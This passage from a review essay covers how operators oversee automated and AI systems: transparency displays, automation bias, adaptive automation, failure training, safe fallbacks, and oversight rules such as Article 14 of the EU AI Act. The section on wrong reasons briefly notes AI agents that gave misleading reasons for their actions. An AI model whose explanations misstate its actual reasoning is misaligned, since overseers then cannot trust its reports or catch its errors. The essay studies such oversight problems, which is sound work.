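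Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information by default and showing it on demand or in particular phases of a flight. That is sensible when pilots are busy, but the adjustable displays in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* failed, which suggests that operators may not ask for the information at the right times. Hiding information that a pilot needs to notice a fault could also be dangerous, as the MCAS crashes show.

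Extra information can do harm even when it is relevant. In an Army experiment that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. It gave some participants no reason, some a short reason such as "dense fog ahead", and some the reason plus the age of the report, such as one hour. The short reason made people less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit, and people became about as complacent as those given no reason.

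The report's age should have been useful, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared. The researchers suggest that participants found the age ambiguous. A display that showed "fog reported an hour ago; no newer report" might have worked better, because it would have made clear what the operator still did not know.

Explanations can also make people check less. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots, working as ground operators, reviewed diversions planned by a computer and verified the plans less when the system was more transparent. This was efficient if the display gave them the information they would have looked up anyway, but complacent if it didn't. The National Academies cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system, even when the explanations added nothing meaningful to what people already knew.

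### Displays that help people change their minds

Most of the information in the SAT model concerns the system's view of events. An operator who has adopted a wrong frame from an AI assistant also needs help questioning that frame.

In the earlier example, an assistant in a power plant told an operator that an outlet pipe was leaking, when the real cause was a supply valve that had drifted partly closed. A perfectly transparent display could report the assistant's reasoning, its confidence and an accurate forecast of the water level, and still leave the operator looking at the wrong pipe. The designer could add four things to the screen:

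| Addition | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The flow into the tank and the flow out, for the past 20 minutes |
| A rival explanation | "A partly closed supply valve would also lower the level" |
| Evidence against the diagnosis | "The floor under the outlet pipe is dry" |
| A marked anomaly | "Inflow is below the expected rate; cause unknown" |

According to the National Academies, Endsley and Wickens stressed the value of showing which raw data a system has used, so that people can recognise its limits and biases. In the tank example, the operator might notice that the assistant had used the water level but ignored the inflow. The operator would also need to see the inflow itself, because a list of the data the assistant used wouldn't show it.

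In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied how much additional information people had while managing unmanned vehicles, and whether the system also recommended a decision. People seemed to examine the information more carefully when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when they had one. Perhaps the recommendation gave them something specific to check. The finding counts against removing the advice and leaving people with only the data. But the designers had selected information relevant to the decision, so the experiment doesn't show whether raw data help people find a cause that nobody has thought of.

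The evidence for showing operators rival explanations is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues recommended letting operators compare several solutions and ask "what if" questions. In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both the original and the proposed route. Adding the agent's reasons brought no general benefit, and among those given the reasons, people who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others. But both cases involved rival plans, and choosing between two routes is different from working out whether a leak or a faulty valve is draining a tank.

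In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots judged the alternatives they had worked out themselves more harshly than the computer's route. An operator might treat a rival explanation the same way if it appears in small print below the preferred one. It may help to show what the operator would expect to see if each explanation were true. With a leak, there should be water on the floor and the inflow should be normal, whereas with a partly closed valve, the floor should be dry and the inflow low. The operator can then look for the evidence that distinguishes them.

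None of these reviews reports a test of whether people abandon a wrong explanation sooner when they are shown evidence against a recommendation. One difficulty is that the system that made the diagnosis may also have to find the evidence against it, and the assistant in the example left out the dry floor. A separate program could compare every reading with what the diagnosis predicts, or a second AI model could look for omissions, as in Shin's radiology experiment.

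The reviews include no test of marking unexplained anomalies either. The closest is the nuclear experiment, in which spoken announcements told crews what had failed and why, whereas an anomaly marker points to something the system can't explain. Markers would also produce false alarms. If a plant has 2,000 readings and one in 1,000 looks odd for harmless reasons each minute, the operator would see two false markers a minute, or 120 an hour. Designers would have to limit the markers to readings that contradict the current diagnosis.

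A fair test of any of these additions would include runs where the diagnosis is right as well as runs where it is wrong, because a display that casts doubt on every diagnosis would also lead operators to drop correct ones.

### When a system gives the wrong reasons

An explanation can help an operator catch a bad recommendation only if it reflects what actually produced the recommendation. Explanations are often most useful when they accurately describe bad reasoning. In the aircraft example, an explanation showing that the system has not checked clearances lets the controller spot the mistake, whereas an assurance that it has considered all relevant factors gives the controller less reason to look.

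Early AI systems could fairly easily give accurate accounts of their reasoning. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infections, explained its advice by listing the rules it had applied. The list was accurate because the rules were the program's reasoning, but the National Academies note that such explanations tended to be long and poorly suited to what people wanted to know.

Modern machine learning has no such list to display. Skraaning and colleagues say developers can either build a model simple enough for people to follow or use a more complex one and add a separate method that explains its outputs afterwards, for example by approximating it with a simpler model. The approximation may match the complex model in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones, when the operator most needs the explanation. A language model can also write its own explanation, but that explanation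 is another output and may not describe how the model reached its answer, as with the AI agents that gave misleading reasons for their actions.

An inaccurate explanation may not help an operator spot a system's errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. If its explanations are accurate, an operator who reads them notices something odd about 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 50 of the 900 right ones. Of the 870 that look sound, only 20, or 2.3%, are wrong. Now suppose the explanations are plausible but unrelated to the system's actual reasoning, and 5% look odd whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Of the 950 that look sound, 95, or 10%, are wrong, which is the same error rate as before the operator read anything.

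The operator may still feel more confident after reading the explanations. The National Academies describe Lee and See's theory of trust, in which people judge a source partly by whether it sounds like an expert. An explanation in the right technical language can therefore earn a pilot's or controller's trust regardless of its content. In the calculation, an operator who became more confident would be worse off than one with no explanation.

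Developers can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites. Suppose a system recommends slowing an aircraft and gives the reason that other traffic blocked a climb. Developers can remove that traffic in a simulator, and if the system still rules out a climb, the stated reason was false or incomplete. One test proves little because several factors may have affected the recommendation, but many tests would show how often the system's explanations are reliable.

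While working, operators can check a system's report of what it is doing against what it does, and within minutes they can compare its forecasts with events. They can rarely check its stated reasons, so somebody has to test those before the system goes into service and again whenever the model changes.

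## Can tasks, training and rules keep the operator involved?

Better displays don't change the operator's job. Employers can also change the job itself so that operators keep making decisions and practising their skills, or train them for when the machine fails. Designers can try to build systems that nobody has to take over in a hurry, and regulators can require any of these measures.

### Leaving more of the task to the operator

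The most direct remedy is to automate less. An operator who still plans actions or carries them out has a reason to follow the process and gets practice at controlling it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how much this helps. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which valves leaked or jammed and sensors broke. One group diagnosed and managed the faults without help. The other three groups each had an aid that diagnosed the faults. One group's aid only gave the diagnosis, another's also listed the necessary actions, and the third's carried out those actions once the student agreed.

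The third aid helped most while students had it. Students using it ordered a repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aids, and the oxygen level stayed out of range for 103 seconds, compared with about 140 with the others. After the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the two less automated aids controlled the system better than they had at the start, because they had been practising. Those who had used the third aid controlled it slightly worse.

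A lower degree of automation therefore protected the students' control skills but slowed their work. When the aids gave their first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, with no significant difference between the more and less automated aids. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. All three aids supplied a diagnosis, so leaving the later steps to the students did not make them diagnose the fault themselves.

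### Handing the task back and forth

Adaptive automation changes how much is automated as the work goes on. It can give the operator more help during busy periods and return tasks during quiet ones, which should prevent overload without leaving the operator idle for hours. The trigger may be the operator's command, an event in the process, a drop in performance or a sign of high workload, such as a change in brain activity.

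*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) is a research review written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It concluded that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found limited evidence that adaptive automation helped operators notice failures and recover from them.

Many of the laboratory studies cannot separate the effect of adapting help to workload from the effect of the help itself. In one, people controlling four simulated drones did 50% better when they got help at moments of high workload than people who got no help, and the help included slowing down the targets. In a better-controlled experiment, one group of students got help with a tracking task whenever their brain activity indicated a high workload. A second group got help on the first group's schedule, regardless of their own workload, and a third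 got it at random. The first group tracked best and reported the least workload, so the timing of the help mattered.

The evidence on situation awareness (SA) is weaker. In a 2009 experiment, students supervising robot vehicles noticed more changes on a map with adaptive automation than with constant automation. Their SA scores were higher under both than under manual control but did not differ between the two, so O'Hara and Higgins are generous in counting the experiment as evidence that adaptive automation improves SA. Other studies in their review did find higher SA with adaptive than with constant automation, though some relied on self-ratings. Kaber's dissertation had also found that the share of time under automation made little difference to SA.

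Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation had a modest benefit for safety, about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of the comparison group. The safety measure combines SA scores with responses to failures, so the figure isn't an estimate for either one alone. Some of the comparison groups also worked manually, which makes it hard to separate the effect of adapting the automation from the effect of having its help at all.

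Switching also creates problems. The operator has to keep track of which tasks are automated, and if a workload measure hovers around the threshold, the automation may change every few seconds. In one experiment in the Commission's review, switching made performance worse when people were already busy, probably because it distracted them. Letting operators decide when to switch avoids surprising them. In another experiment, this improved performance and confidence compared with automatic switching, but it also increased workload because operators had to decide when to ask for help.

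In practice, nuclear designers have preferred to let operators decide how much to automate. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a control system with three settings, in which the operators do everything, the system advises them, or the system acts for them. The French electricity company EDF built a prototype that let operators choose which steps of a procedure to automate, but nobody published an evaluation of it. O'Hara and Higgins found interest in other ways to trigger a change in automation but did not expect plants to use them soon. Their review describes real plants where operators make the decision, but it has no figures on how well that works. Its laboratory evidence is about machines that judge when a person needs help.

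### Manual practice, pauses and rotation

The review also describes NuScale's plans for a plant where at least six licensed operators would run up to 12 small reactors from a single control room. When the reviewers visited in 2016, the company intended to have operators periodically do some normally automated work by hand.

Bainbridge worried that operators' skills would fade, and suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was unrealistic. The reasoning seems sound, but there is almost no data on how much practice people need. None of the studies that Johnson pooled measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after a session with adaptive automation. One found no difference from constant automation, and the other found a slight decline. Practising by hand on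 a live plant also makes control rougher and carries some risk. Simulator practice removes that risk, but it takes operators off shift, and the simulator may not behave as the plant would in the worst conditions.

NuScale also planned pauses. The automation would start up a reactor in several sequences and stop after each one, and the operators would check that it had gone correctly before starting the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar "friction" for people who supervise AI agents. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and seldom switch to slower, more careful reasoning in the middle of a task, so the software should make them stop at important points.

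Stopping people may not be enough. In the experiments on managing unmanned vehicles, messages telling people to slow down and check did not make them more accurate. In the life-support experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the error. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking but not seeing. An operator at a checkpoint could go through every required step in the same way.

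A pause might work better if the operator had to give an answer that requires attention. For example, before the operator isolates a supposedly leaking pipe, the control system could require them to enter what the flow into the tank should be, and only then show the actual flow. A mismatch would be hard to overlook. This idea still needs testing, and it would be slow. Sixty such pauses a day at 40 seconds each would take 40 minutes, so designers would have to save them for actions that are hard to undo.

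Rotating operators addresses fatigue and the decline in vigilance over a long watch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for supervisors of AI agents, along with training in recognising the signs of fatigue, but they report no trial of either. A new arrival doesn't know what has been happening, which is why the manual operators Bainbridge describes came in early. If supervisors changed every 30 minutes and each arrived 15 minutes early, the employer would pay for 45 minutes of work for every 30 minutes covered, 50% more than without the overlap. Without it, a rested operator would take over without knowing the situation. Longer watches would reduce the extra cost but do less to prevent fatigue and lapses in vigilance.

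### Training with machines that fail

The simplest form of training is to tell people that a machine can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared this with letting people experience a failure. They gave 23 engineering students a version of the life-support task and told them all that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

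In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. Three faults later, the aid missed another. The warned group's figure fell to 22%, because by then they had experienced a missed alarm too, and the other group's stayed at 18%.

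For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had learned not to rely on the alarm still trusted the diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the machine performs. This is sensible, but trainers can include only failures that someone has anticipated.

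The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was larger, with 88 students, and tested only wrong diagnoses. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. At the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave all the students a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the advice, compared with two of the 44 who had. Because so few students made the error, an exact test puts the probability of a gap this large at about 5% even if the early failure had no effect. The result therefore needs support from the other experiments.

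The students' trust dropped after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid went on working, but, encouragingly, they kept checking. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. But the session lasted at most about two hours. An operator who sees one staged failure in training and then works with a reliable machine for three years has much longer to lose the habit of checking.

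*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a more pessimistic 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts are susceptible to both. The experiments are compatible with the claim about training if "prevent" means "eliminate". Failure training reduced the errors it was aimed at, but some students still made them, and it did not affect other errors.

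### Practising surprise

Sense-making training tries to prepare people for unrehearsed events. Airline pilots' regular checks use standardised scenarios, so pilots can often predict what will go wrong. In a flight simulator in Delft, researchers gave 20 airline pilots two kinds of practice with engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar propeller aircraft. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. This second group took longer to identify the problems, as intended, because they had to find the right frame themselves.

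In the test, one engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each failure but had not practised landing in this condition, which required them to keep up their speed or use little thrust. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Some of those who failed added power as they lost control, which made the aircraft roll further.

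The pilots also faced a failure unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed display slowly became inaccurate. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem or how well they said they understood it. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, in a way they could apply to a new problem, but there is no sign that it made them better at explaining surprises in general. The groups were small, and because the test followed soon after the practice, the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

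A different approach is to teach people to see a situation as experts do. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, evaluated ShadowBox, a method in which trainees make judgements at several points in a scenario and then compare their choices and reasons with an expert panel's. Both researchers worked for the company of the same name, so an independent trial would be valuable. Agreement with experts is also a limited goal for sense-making, because experts can be wrong. In Kosovo, a trainee who had learned to agree with the officers in charge would have concluded, as they did, that the students were afraid of the bus.

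### Making a fast takeover unnecessary

A safe fallback state is a condition that a machine can enter by itself and stay in until somebody has worked out what is wrong. In 2025, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* advised the US government that any AI system capable of causing harm should return to a safe state when it can't handle the situation, and should behave more cautiously when it is uncertain. The reason, according to the society's one-page position summary, *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, is that people who are out of the loop cannot effectively make up for an AI system's limits.

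A fallback can give operators a lot of time. In NuScale's design, a crew with a serious problem would normally shut the reactor down, and the pool around the reactors could cool them for more than 30 days without mains power. Cars can also have a fallback, though it provides less time. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, the car signals the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, waits at least ten seconds before it starts slowing to a stop.

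General Electric's reactor control system returns to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition. This appears riskier because it gives the operators extra work when they are likely to be busiest. The extra work matters less if the abnormal condition is an emergency shutdown, because the reactor has already stopped its chain reaction. An AI system that switched itself off during an air traffic conflict would leave the controller much worse off.

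A fallback also works only if the machine detects that it needs one. The Uber car in Tempe did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened, and a conflict detector that has no record of a turn will keep showing no conflict. Designers can make a system more cautious, but then it will stop more often without good reason. If 300 self-driving vans each stop unnecessarily twice a day, and a supervisor needs two minutes to check a van before each restart, the checks take 20 hours a day, and the supervisor may soon start approving restarts without looking.

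### Testing the person and the machine together

An AI system that rarely fails in tests and operators who handle failures well in tests can still be unsafe together, because operators expect trouble during a test and may not be watching at work. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society therefore wants realistic trials with representative users before anyone deploys AI in safety-critical work. Developers would have to show that operators can notice when the AI is performing badly and take control in time, even when they are bored or distracted by other tasks.

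This is the right test, but doing it well takes many operators, because each can be truly surprised only once. If 20 operators were tested and the real failure rate were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 20 would take over in time. A result of 20 successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate nearly that high. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of takeovers fail would require 299 operators and no failures. Few employers of air traffic controllers or reactor crews could spare that many people. A trial with only a handful of operators can still expose a bad design.

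The society wants developers to provide new training with every software update, and an update can also invalidate the earlier trial. Repeating the training and the trial for each small change would be impractical, so developers would need a way to identify the changes that affect what an operator has to notice or do.

The society also asks that AI-assisted operation be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it isn't. That may be too strict, because a regulator who insisted on equal safety during failures might reject a more reliable machine that caused fewer accidents overall. The total number of expected accidents is a better standard, provided it includes accidents that follow failed takeovers.

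### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
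- intervene or stop it

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the high-risk uses it lists, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management, were to apply from August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date was August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 does not apply directly to most AI in cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those industries.

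Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias seems weak given the results of the training experiments. Bahner and colleagues told all their students that the aid could fail, and most of those who received only this warning missed the first failure. Article 14 also does not require evidence that a person in the overseer's position would notice a failure in time. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks generally for the same reason: they list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether overseers realistically can.

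Aviation rules are more specific about equipment. European and American standards for large aircraft, both numbered 25.1302, require that equipment behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Where safety depends on it, the equipment must also make the crew aware of the effects of their actions. Manufacturers must show that trained crews can use the equipment safely, and may do so partly by testing it with pilots in simulators. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes further, asking designers of systems that work closely with people to support the user's situation awareness. Since 2019, the FAA has required US airline pilots to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

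The nuclear power industry comes closest to proving that operators can do what designers expect of them. In its review guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designer of a new control room to test complete crews and equipment together in a realistic simulator, a step called integrated system validation. This is guidance rather than a law about AI. The crews also know they are being tested, so the test can't fully reproduce a quiet night shift.

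The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society also wants developers to be liable for how their AI systems perform. It argues that holding users accountable is inappropriate when they often have little understanding of what a system can do in a particular situation. Liability would give developers a reason to find out which failures supervisors can catch before selling a system that depends on them. But a rule that always excused the user would go too far, since the operator in Tempe did not need to understand the car's software to know that she should be watching the road.
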